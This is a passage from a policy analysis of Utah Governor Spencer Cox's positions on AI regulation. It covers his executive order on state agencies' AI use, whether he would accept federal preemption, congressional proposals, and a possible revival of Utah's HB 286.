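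His next formal step on AI was an executive order, signed on 6 October, on how Utah's own agencies use the technology. The order, described in KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*, provides for staff training, safeguards against cyberattacks and "rogue AI agents," openness about AI's role in decisions, and human review of automated decisions that affect people's rights. It puts no duties on AI developers. The White House had no obvious reason to object, because its own framework leaves states in charge of the AI they use.

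### Would he accept preemption in return for a federal law?

A federal law on frontier AI could set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor), or it could override stricter state laws so that companies face one set of rules (a ceiling). Many in the industry want a ceiling and might accept new federal duties to get it.

*Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework* (Huntsman, 2026) reported that Cox's letter described his framework as a "national floor" and not a ceiling. Taken at face value, that rejects the trade. The wording is somewhat unclear, because "his framework" could mean either the national rules he was proposing or Utah's existing laws, which he had offered in December as a template for other states. On either reading, states would stay free to do more.

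The word "consistent" in Cox's own post fits poorly with a federal floor, which would make only the minimum requirements consistent. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois could remain in force alongside the national one, and a developer would still have to compare four sets of rules.

Cox has also been willing before to see other states' laws overridden. In June 2025 he hoped Congress would block "the bad kind of regulation" and spare Utah's, even though Congress was then offering no federal standard. Utah would lose little from a federal limit on state rules for frontier AI, since it has no such rules.

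Cox publicly opposed full preemption in September, and there is no public sign that he has offered to trade state authority for a federal law. He might still accept a federal ceiling that states could not exceed if it covered only the development of frontier models, imposed real duties, and let states keep protecting children from chatbots. That would fit what he has said since 2025, except for his remark about a floor. A law that also displaced state chatbot rules would be much harder for him to accept, because it would take away the one power he has defended every time.

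On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Family Studies and Encode AI asked senators to establish "a strong floor" in federal law and let states add to it. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition went further than Cox had in his. It called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies decide how much to disclose when openness is voluntary.

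### Where Congress stood by early December 2026

Congress had several proposals but no agreement. In June a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development met "withering criticism" from important members of both parties, Levy reported. By August the House had another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, for oversight of the most advanced systems. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claimed that Washington was getting closer to a federal framework every day. Senators were also working on a framework in mid-September, according to the coalition's letter.

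The state attorneys general who wrote to Congress on 24 September wanted federal "safety protocols" as well as regulation, according to *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (Lund, 2026).

Two months later, on 24 November, Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator from Utah, complained that the country had "rushed AI along without regulating safeguards" to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips it would need to overtake the United States. KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reported his complaint and that Trump had recently agreed to "joint guardrails" with China without specifying them. That agreement is hard to reconcile with his statement in September that a strong president was guardrail enough, but an understanding with China would not by itself preempt any state law.

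If Fiefia brings a new version of HB 286 to Utah's legislature in January, he can point out that Cox has since asked for incident reports and whistleblower protection, two provisions of the old bill. Cox can reply that he asked Congress for them. But Cox also said in December 2025 that states must act if Congress cannot, and he did not say how long they should wait.
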